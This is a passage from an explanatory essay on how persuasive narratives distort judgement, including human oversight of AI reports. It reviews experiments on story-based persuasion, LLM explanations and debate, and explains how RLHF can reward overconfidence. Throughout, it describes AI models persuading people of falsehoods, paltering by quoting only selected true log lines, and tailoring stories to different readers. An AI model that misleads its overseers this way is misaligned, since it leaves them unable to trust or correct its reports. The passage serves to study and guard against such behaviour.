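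In earlier interviews, jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories but understood the verdicts in the same way. This fits the model, but the jurors might have picked a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it. To find out whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie played 130 students a summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. They varied only the order. Each side's evidence came either in the order the events had happened, which makes a story easy to build, or in the order witnesses had given it at the trial.

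| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Chose "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Order of witnesses | 78% |
| Order of witnesses | Order of witnesses | 63% |
| Order of events | Order of events | 59% |
| Order of witnesses | Order of events | 31% |

The share of guilty verdicts varied by 47 percentage points, although everyone heard the same 100 statements. Better memory for the orderly evidence does not seem to explain this, because in a later experiment the ease of building a story affected verdicts even though participants remembered the evidence equally well in every condition. The students decided alone after listening to a tape, so the effect may be smaller in a real jury that deliberates.

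Verdicts were similar whichever order the two sides used, as long as both used the same one. The danger for an overseer is therefore a report that presents one explanation as a clear story and the other as scattered facts. If the payment agent describes the settings change step by step and spreads the evidence for database overload through an appendix, the manager will have all the facts but can easily build only the story about the settings change.

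### Choosing the story that fits best

Tversky and Kahneman considered whether the students had judged how well each option explained Linda's description, rather than how probable it was. The description is more probable if she is a feminist bank teller than if she is just any bank teller. A narrative's *fit* is how probable the observed facts would be if the narrative were true. The researchers rejected judging by fit as a general explanation, because people made the same mistake in predicting a tennis final, where there was no description to explain. But fit is the basis of the leading mathematical account of how false stories beat true ones.

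Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, consider a listener who knows the facts but needs other people to suggest what they mean. Call the facts *h* and the possible states of the world *ω*. In the payment case, *h* is the logs, and *ω* is whether the settings or the database was at fault. Before seeing the facts, the listener gives each state a probability *μ*₀(*ω*). A story *m* specifies how probable the facts would be in each state, *π*ₘ(*h* | *ω*). The fit of the story is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the listener's prior beliefs:

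Pr(*h* | *m*, *μ*₀) = Σ *π*ₘ(*h* | *ω*) *μ*₀(*ω*)

(The sum becomes an integral if the state can take any value in a range, such as a success rate.) The listener adopts story *m* over a rival *m*′ if

Pr(*h* | *m*, *μ*₀) ≥ Pr(*h* | *m*′, *μ*₀)

and then updates by the winning story, using Bayes' rule:

*μ*(*ω* | *h*, *m*) = *π*ₘ(*h* | *ω*) *μ*₀(*ω*) / Pr(*h* | *m*, *μ*₀)

The listener updates rationally but chooses between the stories badly, without asking how plausible each one was before anyone saw the facts or how many others its author tried first.

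Their example is an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. Suppose all five start-ups had the same chance of success, and an investor who doesn't know that chance starts by treating every possible value as equally likely. Under this true story, the record has a probability of 1.7%, and the investor forecasts a 57% chance that the next start-up will succeed. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count. The record is more probable under this story, at 8.3%, so the investor adopts it and forecasts an 80% chance of success.

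Persuaders still face a limit, because a story that greatly changes the listener's beliefs cannot fit the facts very well. No story can give the facts a probability above 1 in any state. By Bayes' rule, its fit therefore can't exceed the listener's prior probability for a state divided by the probability they give that state after accepting the story. Suppose the manager gives database overload a 25% chance before reading the logs. A story that raises this to 75% can make the logs at most 33% probable (25/75), while one that raises it only to 30% can make them up to 83% probable (25/30). If the manager already has an explanation that makes the logs 50% probable, only the second story can beat it.

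This protects people well when the truth explains the facts well, but much less when the facts involve a lot of chance, since any particular run of random outcomes is improbable even under the true story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that more data can help a persuader, because a longer record offers more places to claim that something changed.

### A false story that fits eleven times better

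Suppose a company has a 50% chance of success every year, and that its last ten years, with S for success and F for failure, were

F F F S F S S S F S.

The true story gives this exact record a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. An adviser claims that things changed after year 3, when the success rate rose from 10% to 71%. The record has three failures before that point, and five successes and two failures after it, so the fit of the adviser's story is

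0.9³ × 0.71⁵ × 0.29² ≈ 0.011.

The false story fits the facts about eleven times as well as the true one, so a listener who chooses by fit will adopt it and forecast a 71% chance of success next year instead of 50%.

The adviser could also claim a higher current rate. If the rest of the story stays the same, claiming 90% lowers the fit to 0.0043, and claiming 95% lowers it to 0.0014. Both versions still fit better than the true story. At 97% the fit is below 0.0006, which is worse than the true story's.

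But the adviser looked at the record before choosing year 3 and the two rates. A fairer test is to ask how well the record fits the general claim that *some* change happened, without using the record to choose the details. There are nine points at which the rate could have changed. For each one, take the average fit over all possible rates before and after the change, treating every rate as equally probable. For a stretch of *n* years with *k* successes, this average is

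*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

A change after year 3 gives 1/4 for the first three years and 1/168 for the other seven, which multiply to about 0.0015. The average over all nine possible change points is about 0.0006, which is lower than the true story's fit.

| Story | Fit | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rate of 50% (true) | 0.00098 | 50% |
| Change after year 3, from 10% to 71% | 0.011 | 71% |
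| Some change, with its date and rates unknown | 0.0006 | 64% |
| Steady rate, with its value unknown | 0.0004 | 50% |

The false story beat the true one because it was chosen after seeing the data. An adviser who can choose both rates at that point can always fit the record at least as well as the truth does, because they can set both to the true rate of 50%. Someone who initially thought a steady 50% and some change were equally likely should now give the change a probability of only 39%, and forecast 56%.

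The averaging does not always make the true story fit better. The last row of the table shows that, for a listener who doesn't know the steady rate would be 50%, a change at some unknown date still fits about 1.7 times better than no change. This is much weaker support than a factor of eleven, but ten years of data can mildly favor a false story by chance, and no method of comparing stories prevents that.

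### Advisers and investors

Barron and Fries (2024) tested this kind of problem in an experiment in *Narrative Persuasion*. Online participants played advisers or investors, and both saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, that this had changed its success rate, and that the date of the change and the success rates before and after it were random. The adviser sent the investor a story consisting of a date and two rates. The investor then estimated the current success rate.

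The investor won a £3.75 bonus with probability 1 − (*a* − *t*)², where *a* was the investor's estimate and *t* was the true rate, so an accurate estimate gave the best chance of winning. A third of the advisers had the same incentive. Another third wanted the investor's estimate to be as high as possible, and won with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)². The rest wanted it to be as low as possible, and won with probability 1 − *a*². Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

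Advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction that paid the advisers more. They did this when they knew the true process, and also when investors knew that the advisers had only the same ten years of data as they did. A rational investor should have ignored the advisers in the second case, because they had no extra information. Advisers also adjusted parts of the story that didn't affect anybody's pay. Those who wanted a high estimate overstated the current rate and understated the earlier one, which is how the false story in the worked example fits the data.

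In another part of the experiment, each investor chose between two unlabelled stories, one from a human adviser and one from a computer program. In the first round, the program gave the true process, but investors chose the human's story 49% of the time, about what random choice would produce. The true story therefore had no noticeable advantage. A third of the human advisers wanted investors to be accurate, so the 49% doesn't measure how often investors chose a biased story.

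### What a rival story changes

In the later rounds, the program always gave the true current rate but varied the history that went with it. The history was either the one that best fitted the data or one drawn at random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the program's history fitted well than when it was random, even though only the current rate affected their pay. A correct conclusion can therefore lose support because its explanation is poor.

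Human advisers saw the program's story before writing their own. When the program's story fitted the facts better, the advisers' stories did too, and advisers with a reason to mislead made somewhat less biased claims. The improvement in fit was clear, but the reduction in bias was only borderline significant in one of the two analyses. Competition thus seems to restrain a persuader most when the rival story is good, and a weak alternative, which an adviser might include for appearances, provides little protection.

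Schwartzstein and Sunderam are less hopeful about competition. In their model, the story that fits the data best wins, and the true story rarely fits noisy data best. An honest adviser may therefore do better by telling a false history that leads to the correct forecast, because the true history would lose to a rival's story. When competing stories fit very well, people also stay close to their earlier beliefs, so the facts may hardly change anyone's mind. Barron and Fries did not directly test whether a well-fitting history beats the true one, because they compared it with a random history instead.

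Fit influenced investors' choices but was far from determining them. The researchers estimated from those choices that raising a story's fit by a tenth of the range from worst possible to best made investors about 3 percentage points more likely to adopt it. The same estimate implies that even the best-fitting story would lose about one time in five to a story that made the data impossible.

### Three protections that failed

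Barron and Fries then tried to protect investors in three ways, each with 90 new investors. They told one group exactly what their adviser stood to gain. They had another write down its own explanation of the data before hearing the adviser's. For the last group, they hid the data from the advisers, who still knew the true process but could no longer fit a story to the exact data.

None of these measures had a detectable effect on the average investor. Without protection, investors whose advisers had a reason to mislead them missed the true rate by about 15 points. Disclosing the incentive reduced the error by an estimated 0.7 points, hiding the data reduced it by 0.1, and writing an explanation first increased it by 0.5. Given the margins of error, a small benefit is possible, but one of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

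Disclosure made investors more sceptical of true stories as well as false ones. About 30% of the stories from advisers with a reason to mislead were true. Disclosure reduced investors' errors by about 1.6 points when the adviser had lied, and increased them by about 2.4 points when the adviser had told the truth. The increase was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two cases was. Warning a manager that an AI's training rewards it for sounding convincing might have the same weakness, because it gives the manager a reason to doubt every report but doesn't help them tell which ones are wrong.

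A further test compared a bare claim about the current rate with the same claim accompanied by the adviser's history. On average, the history made no difference. Compared with no history, the worst-fitting histories left investors about 3 points further from the adviser's claim, while the best-fitting ones left them less than 1 point closer. In this experiment, a bad explanation reduced the adviser's influence more than a good one increased it. That is somewhat reassuring, but a persuader who can see the data has no need to send a bad explanation.

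### When disclosing everything backfires

Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, shows that giving people all the facts to protect them from a false story can leave them worse off than giving them none. In the model, an honest researcher designs a study, a politician interprets the result, and a voter chooses between their stories by how well each fits the result.

Suppose the voter thinks a policy has a 40% chance of being good. Supporting a good policy is worth 2 to her, supporting a bad one is worth 0, and opposing either is worth 1, so she will support the policy if she comes to think it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The researcher runs a study that always gives favourable evidence if the policy is good and unfavourable evidence if it is bad. The politician wants her to support the policy whether it is good or bad.

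If the evidence is favourable, everyone agrees. If it is unfavourable, the politician claims that a good policy would always produce such evidence, while a bad one would produce it only two-thirds of the time. His story gives the evidence a probability of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2/3, or 80%, while the researcher's true account gives it 60%, the chance that the policy was bad. The voter therefore adopts the politician's story and updates her belief that the policy is good to 0.4/0.8, or 50%, which is just enough for her to support a policy that the study has proved to be bad.

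The researcher can prevent this with a less informative study, which gives unfavourable evidence every time the policy is bad and half the time when it is good. Unfavourable evidence is then 80% probable under the true account as well. Jain assumes that the voter believes the researcher in a tie, so the voter lowers her estimate to 25% and opposes the policy.

| What the study reveals | Politician interprets it | Voter's average payoff |
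|---|---|---|
| Everything | No | 1.4 |
| Part | Yes | 1.2 |
| Nothing | Yes | 1.0 |
| Everything | Yes | 0.8 |

The result depends on what the voter believed at the start. If she had given the policy less than a one-in-three chance of being good, no story could have brought her to 50% and also beaten the truth on fit, so full disclosure would have been best. The result also assumes that she judges stories only by fit and ignores the politician's motives. Jain proves what follows from these assumptions but does not test them on people.

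An AI adviser still shouldn't hide evidence. The payment agent can't redesign last night's logs, and an engineer may need the lines it leaves out. But the model gives a good reason not to treat a complete appendix as a safeguard. If the manager relies on somebody else to explain the logs, having all of them may not protect him from a false explanation.

### From simple tasks to real reports

The experiments gave people a few clear facts, but real reports are harder to judge. An investor in Barron and Fries' experiment could see all ten outcomes and knew that exactly one change had happened. The manager faces thousands of log lines and many possible causes, and will probably read only the lines that the agent selected. So the agent chooses which facts the manager sees as well as the story, which wasn't possible in the experiment. The agent can also compare many stories with the logs before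 it writes one.

An AI can also tailor its stories to different readers. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, a persuader does better with private messages because listeners start from different beliefs. If the agent writes separately to the manager and the bank, it could send each the version they are most likely to accept, and neither would notice that the versions differ.

Unlike the investors, the manager can question the agent, ask an engineer, or have somebody test the explanation on a copy of the system. The investors could check a story only against the ten outcomes, and they didn't learn how they had done until the end.

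Most people also probably don't choose stories by how well they fit the facts. Barron and Fries's *Narrative Persuasion: A Brief Introduction* (2024) reviews an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen in which participants chose between causal explanations of a set of data. About 40% of students used the data to rule out explanations, and a markedly smaller share of the public did. Other participants commonly chose the explanation that promised the highest payoff, or the one that called for the smallest investment. The manager might likewise prefer to blame the settings because undoing a change is cheaper than buying database capacity, and a true story that fits the facts better would not do much to overcome that preference.

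A story's causal structure also affects how persuasive it is. The same review describes work in which Charles and Kendall gave people data with one of two causal accounts. In one, an action changed a second factor, which in turn changed the outcome. In the other, the action and the second factor each affected the outcome separately. People found the chain more persuasive, and it came to mind more easily when they looked for a cause themselves. This is a particular problem for the outage report because the false account is a chain from settings to retries to overload, while "either the settings or the database" has the less persuasive structure.

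People also process narratives more easily than other text, as *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* (2021) found in an experiment with 554 people. The numerical tasks may therefore understate how well a written story persuades.

In a study by Graeber and colleagues, also in the review, verbal explanations still improved people's decisions overall. Participants took a financial quiz after seeing other participants' answers, either alone or with an explanation. The explanations made them more likely to copy correct answers but no less likely to copy wrong ones. If the same is true of outage reports, an explanation will help the manager accept the agent's answer when it is right but will not help him reject it when it is wrong.

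## What does a narrative explanation from an AI do to human judgement?

An explanation from an AI usually makes people more willing to accept its answer, but in most experiments it does much less to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could count people's mistakes. The manager's question about the outage may never have a known answer.

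### More reliance without better decisions

People find AI narratives convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) cites a study in which general users preferred AI-written stories to the technical explanations they were based on at least 90% of the time. The paper's own experiment tested whether such stories improve decisions.

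In one study, 320 people recruited online each saw 20 profiles. Half judged whether an adult earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which were right for roughly 67 to 76% of the profiles. One group saw only the predictions. Three other groups also saw narratives supporting them, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

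The researchers expected the more persuasive narratives to make people less accurate, but found no detectable difference in accuracy between the four groups (p = 0.44). However, people who read neutral narratives followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Persuasive narratives had a similar effect that fell just short of significance. Extreme narratives had a smaller effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

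People followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming measurably more accurate, perhaps because the gain was too small to detect or because accepting more wrong predictions cancelled it out. Suppose the AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a narrative makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 correct decisions and lose 1.5, a net gain of 2 in 100, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The gain disappears if acceptance of wrong predictions rises 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, but they had not planned that analysis in advance, and it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

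Two other results also suggest that the persuasive styles work less well. About 23% of the people who read them were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of the others, although this difference was not significant. People took longest to decide after reading the extreme narratives.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers used profiles from the same set. People who were given information about the model's uncertainty made better decisions than people who saw only the prediction. Neither experiment compared uncertainty information directly with a narrative, but together they suggest that the payment agent's 60% may help the manager more than a well-written account of the settings change.

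### Length and hedging

A longer explanation can raise confidence without giving people a better basis for it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models to exam or trivia questions. Participants used only the model's explanation to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They didn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

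The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. Most of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful therefore never reached the reader.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The shortest had a median of nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", while the longest had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which were right. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word ones.

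The researchers also varied whether the explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. The wording did not depend on the model's internal confidence, so some readers saw "I am sure" attached to a doubtful answer. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers of these explanations were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the ordinary explanations.

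This simulates honest hedging but doesn't test it, because no participant dealt with an AI whose hedges were reliable from start to finish. Such an AI might do better, since readers could learn to depend on its hedges. The matched wording also didn't improve people's own answers to the exam questions. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right in 39% of those cases.

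Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give people a better one, at least when they don't know the subject. But the manager can act on the agent's doubt by keeping the database engineer on call, even without finding the true cause.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people tend to rely on a model's plain, unhedged statements even more than on statements it marks as certain. The effect of a hedge also varies by language. When bilingual participants chose between relying on an AI's answer and looking it up, they were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. A number might avoid some of this variation, as it did in the studies of climate reports.

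### Arguments for and against

An AI could also give the reader reasons to doubt its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on 125 high-school graduates. Each saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

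One group of 25 saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full chain of thought (the "trace"), a summary of it, a later explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The "Wrong answers accepted" column shows the overreliance rate.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
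|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, although they conclude that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. They also write that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but their figures show that summaries and full traces did too, though full traces increased rejection of wrong answers by only a fifth of a point. The two-sided explanation produced the least false trust and the fewest accepted wrong answers, but tied with the full trace on correct judgements.

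All of these differences could be due to chance. The results section gives no significance tests, and each group made only about 200 judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, the 6.6-point gap in correct judgements between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone would have a margin of error of about 10 points. An experiment would need nearly 900 judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The 11-point gap in wrong answers accepted between two-sided and one-sided explanations has a margin of error of about 14 points.

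The ranking also depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 90% of the time, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, readers of full traces would judge 72% of the answers correctly and readers of two-sided explanations 66%. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90% correctly. A format that encourages doubt is most useful when the AI is often wrong.

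The content of the opposing case probably matters too. In the example Palod and colleagues print, the AI's answer is correct, and the case against it lists mistakes somebody *might* make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the solution. The payment agent can write a better opposing case because it has real evidence for database overload. It can also give the two cases probabilities of 60% and 25%, whereas the prompt for the two-sided explanations gave each side the same word limit and didn't ask for probabilities.

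Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more often than any other kind. Yet a different model had written that explanation afterwards. They rated the full trace helpful only 57% of the time. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, far too many for an AI that was right half the time, and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace may sometimes be a useful warning, which an AI would remove by tidying the trace up.

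Palod and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong, but links to sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. This suggests the agent should leave conflicting log entries visible, even if they make the narrative less coherent.

### Debates between two AIs

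In an *AI debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less about the subject than they do. Researchers hope each AI will expose the other's errors. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

The first large experiments with language models, in 2024, were encouraging. According to *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), one of them showed that debates between persuasive models lead to more truthful answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended the comparison to disputed factual claims, on which judges may already have opinions. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy for all five kinds of judge, one human and four AI.

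Debate seems to help, but human judges were right only 70.1% of the time after one. Two language models without further instructions did about as well, at 69.8% and 70.7%. Models given human-like personas did significantly better, at 77.3% and 78.5%.

The results don't show that every AI can replace a human judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) state their finding in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The two papers need not conflict, because a model can match people's final accuracy without being able to correct a mistaken first judgement. But a company that wants a small, cheap model to judge debates about its outages should first test whether good arguments change that model's verdicts.

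Consultancy is also a weak baseline for evaluating debate. A consultant argues for its assigned answer even when that answer is wrong, so adding an AI to argue the other side should help. An honest adviser would instead report how likely each cause is and the evidence for it. Debate's advantage over consultancy doesn't show that debate would beat such a calibrated report, though debate may still be the safer choice if the company can't tell whether the adviser is honest.

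Causal questions fit the format less well than disputed facts do. The payment agent example has at least three possible answers, and the settings change and the database load may have caused the failure together. If one AI has to blame the settings and the other the database, neither has a reason to suggest that both were necessary. The judge also picks a winner, but the manager needs to know whether the losing explanation still has more than a 2.5% chance of being true.

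### Persuading people with true statements

Some explanations improve people's accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in one of eight styles. The advice drew on passages that contained the evidence needed to judge each claim. Average accuracy rose from 56% before the advice to 72% after it. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 points, and a plain statement of the key evidence also helped significantly. Advice made up mostly of probing questions did not improve accuracy, although people spent longer on those claims.

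Even some styles designed to mislead or provoke distrust improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that people examined the claims more carefully once they noticed something wrong with the advice. A simpler possibility is that the advice often still contained the evidence. The experiment can't separate style from content very well, because each style came with its own five claims, and the researchers wrote most of the advice by hand.

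Readers' confidence rose after explanations in all eight styles, including those that didn't make them more accurate. The style they liked best, which added side details to the evidence, did not significantly improve their accuracy. People's confidence and preferences are therefore poor substitutes for checking whether they reached the right answer.

An AI arguing for a particular conclusion can select evidence that supports it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. The first of three studies used a version without most of its safety training. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an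 instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training mostly removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with accurate arguments only | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two studies, the model was on average about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at refuting one. In the first study, however, 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. But people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, and their general trust in AI rose more after hearing them.

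Requiring accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by more than half but left the effect of refuting one almost unchanged. The drop occurred partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. In some of these, it began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it set out the facts. The instruction also weakened the model's arguments when it did argue for the theory.

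The remaining 4.8 points matter to anyone who plans to check an AI's report line by line. In the third study, another AI rated the accuracy of the model's claims at an average of 90 out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and 91 when it argued against it. Where the claims in favour were most accurate, belief still rose by about 8 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The payment agent could do the same by quoting only genuine log lines and omitting those that point to the database. An instruction to be truthful is worth including, but it should also require the AI to report evidence against its main conclusion.

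Corrections worked well in the first study. After the AI had argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. The researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, so the drop may not last. The correction also required someone to know which claims were false.

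### Learning whom to trust

If the manager works with the agent for months, he might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this over five short conversations. In the clearest of their four experiments, 420 students answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received an AI's advice on five of them. For the first four, the AI always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had given correctly, with an average confidence of 95%.

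Half of the students learned the right answer after each question. Some talked with the AI, and others saw only its answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Form of advice | Learned the right answers | AI had been right | AI had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
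| Answer only | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answers became much more sceptical of an AI that had misled them. Students who didn't learn them were no more sceptical of it than of an AI that had always been right. If anything they were less sceptical, though the 10-point difference was not significant. Overall, conversation with the AI persuaded 42% of students to give up a correct answer, compared with 17% for the AI's answer alone.

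Feedback helps less when people are unsure to begin with. In an earlier experiment, students had little confidence about the fifth and last question, and 61% accepted the AI's answer to it even after seeing the AI get the first four wrong. In a similar experiment without feedback, 89% accepted the AI's fifth answer after four wrong answers, and 90% did after four right ones.

The students noticed some false arguments. On the first four questions of the larger experiment, without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The students were fairly confident about these questions, and their own knowledge probably helped. But resisting a bad argument did not make them trust the AI less later. A manager who rejects one implausible explanation may still believe the next.

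In the fourth experiment, people accepted advice 83% of the time when it came from the language model GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it came from other participants. On the last question, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood, while human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time. The researchers could not establish that arguing for the truth helped human advisers more than it helped GPT-5, but GPT-5's success with false answers is worrying by itself.

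These assistants had instructions to persuade, and an AI that is always wrong is an extreme case. Still, the need for feedback is a serious problem for causal explanations, because the manager often can't check them. The company could provide some feedback by breaking test copies of the payment service in known ways and having the agent explain the failures. The manager would then see how often a convincing explanation was wrong.

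### Expert overseers and causal questions

Across the studies, arguments and explanations can raise people's confidence or acceptance more than their ability to judge. The findings on remedies are much less consistent. Honest hedging, two-sided explanations and debate all look promising, but the evidence for hedging comes from a simulation, the gains from two-sided explanations are within the margin of error, and comparing debate with consultancy overstates its benefits.

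None of these studies tested professionals deciding what to do about a real event in their own field while its cause was still in doubt. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, and most of the questions had one correct answer. An engineer who has run the payment service for years might spot a weak link in an explanation that a volunteer would miss. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they already knew the solution to a problem correctly judged 80% of the AI's answers without seeing an explanation, so they needed one less.

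Two-sided explanations may even distract people who say they know the solution. With arguments on both sides, these people were right only 61.5% of the time, though that could be as few as 8 correct judgements out of 13. A good story can mislead experts too, as it did the physicians who committed the conjunction fallacy.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with on-call engineers and copies of a real service. They would cause failures in known ways, including some that required two faults at once, and give the engineers logs too long to read in full. Some engineers would get a single causal story, some would get the same story with likelihoods for other possible causes, and others would get the evidence for and against each cause. The researchers should measure what the engineers do as well as which cause they name, since an engineer can name the wrong cause and still keep the right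 colleague on call.

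## How does training come to reward persuasion?

Developers use people's judgements of AI answers to train later versions of the AI. If those people can't check the facts, a convincing false story can earn at least as much reward as a true one. The standard method for training on these judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which turns approval into a training signal in three steps.

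### From a preference to a habit

People first compare answers. Suppose a rater has to pick the better of two reports on the payment failure. One gives the agent's probability for each cause, while the other tells only the story of the settings change. Without the logs, the rater can judge which report is clearer but not which is more accurate. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors and inconsistencies had little weight in people's overall scores. It suggests that raters form a first impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge particular errors. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters short of time may go by superficial features, and those who are unsure but have to answer may record a preference they don't have.

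Developers then train a *reward model* to predict the raters' choices. It reads a request *x* and an answer, and gives the answer a score *R*. If raters chose answer *a* over answer *b*, training adjusts the scores to reduce

−log *σ*(*R*(*x*, *a*) − *R*(*x*, *b*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function *σ* turns the difference between two scores into the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer. Nothing in the formula measures truth. If raters choose the single story 70% of the time, its best-fitting score is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

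In the last step, developers train the AI to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

odds after training = odds before training × e^(difference in score/*β*).

If the AI was equally likely to write either report before training, and *β* is 0.2, it will write the single story about 99% of the time afterward. Real training only approximates this result, but the example shows how a 70% majority among raters can become an almost fixed habit. The AI doesn't need to intend to deceive. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that such training produces indifference to truth, which is different from lying.

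### How raters and reward models treat doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined public collections of comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters were therefore biased against hedges but did not prefer emphatic phrases to plain statements.

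The reward model trained on these collections had a much stronger bias than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with responses such as "I think it's". Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, emphatic wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. By the formula above, the gap between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, but their actual choices were much closer to even. Such short responses may exaggerate the bias, because the reward model had little else to score.

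In a separate experiment, people relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones, so training that rewards plain statements still rewards sounding sure.

Raters may have had a good reason to reject hedged answers. When the researchers prompted nine language models to answer exam questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. A rater who always picked the more accurate answer would often reject the hedged one. A reward model could learn from these choices to give every hedge a lower score, including honest ones, even if no rater disliked hedging itself.

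Reward models show a similar bias towards stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Reward models consistently favoured the high-scored copy of an answer over the low-scored copy, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected that answer. The researchers also found that language models' stated confidence varied widely before training on human preferences and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

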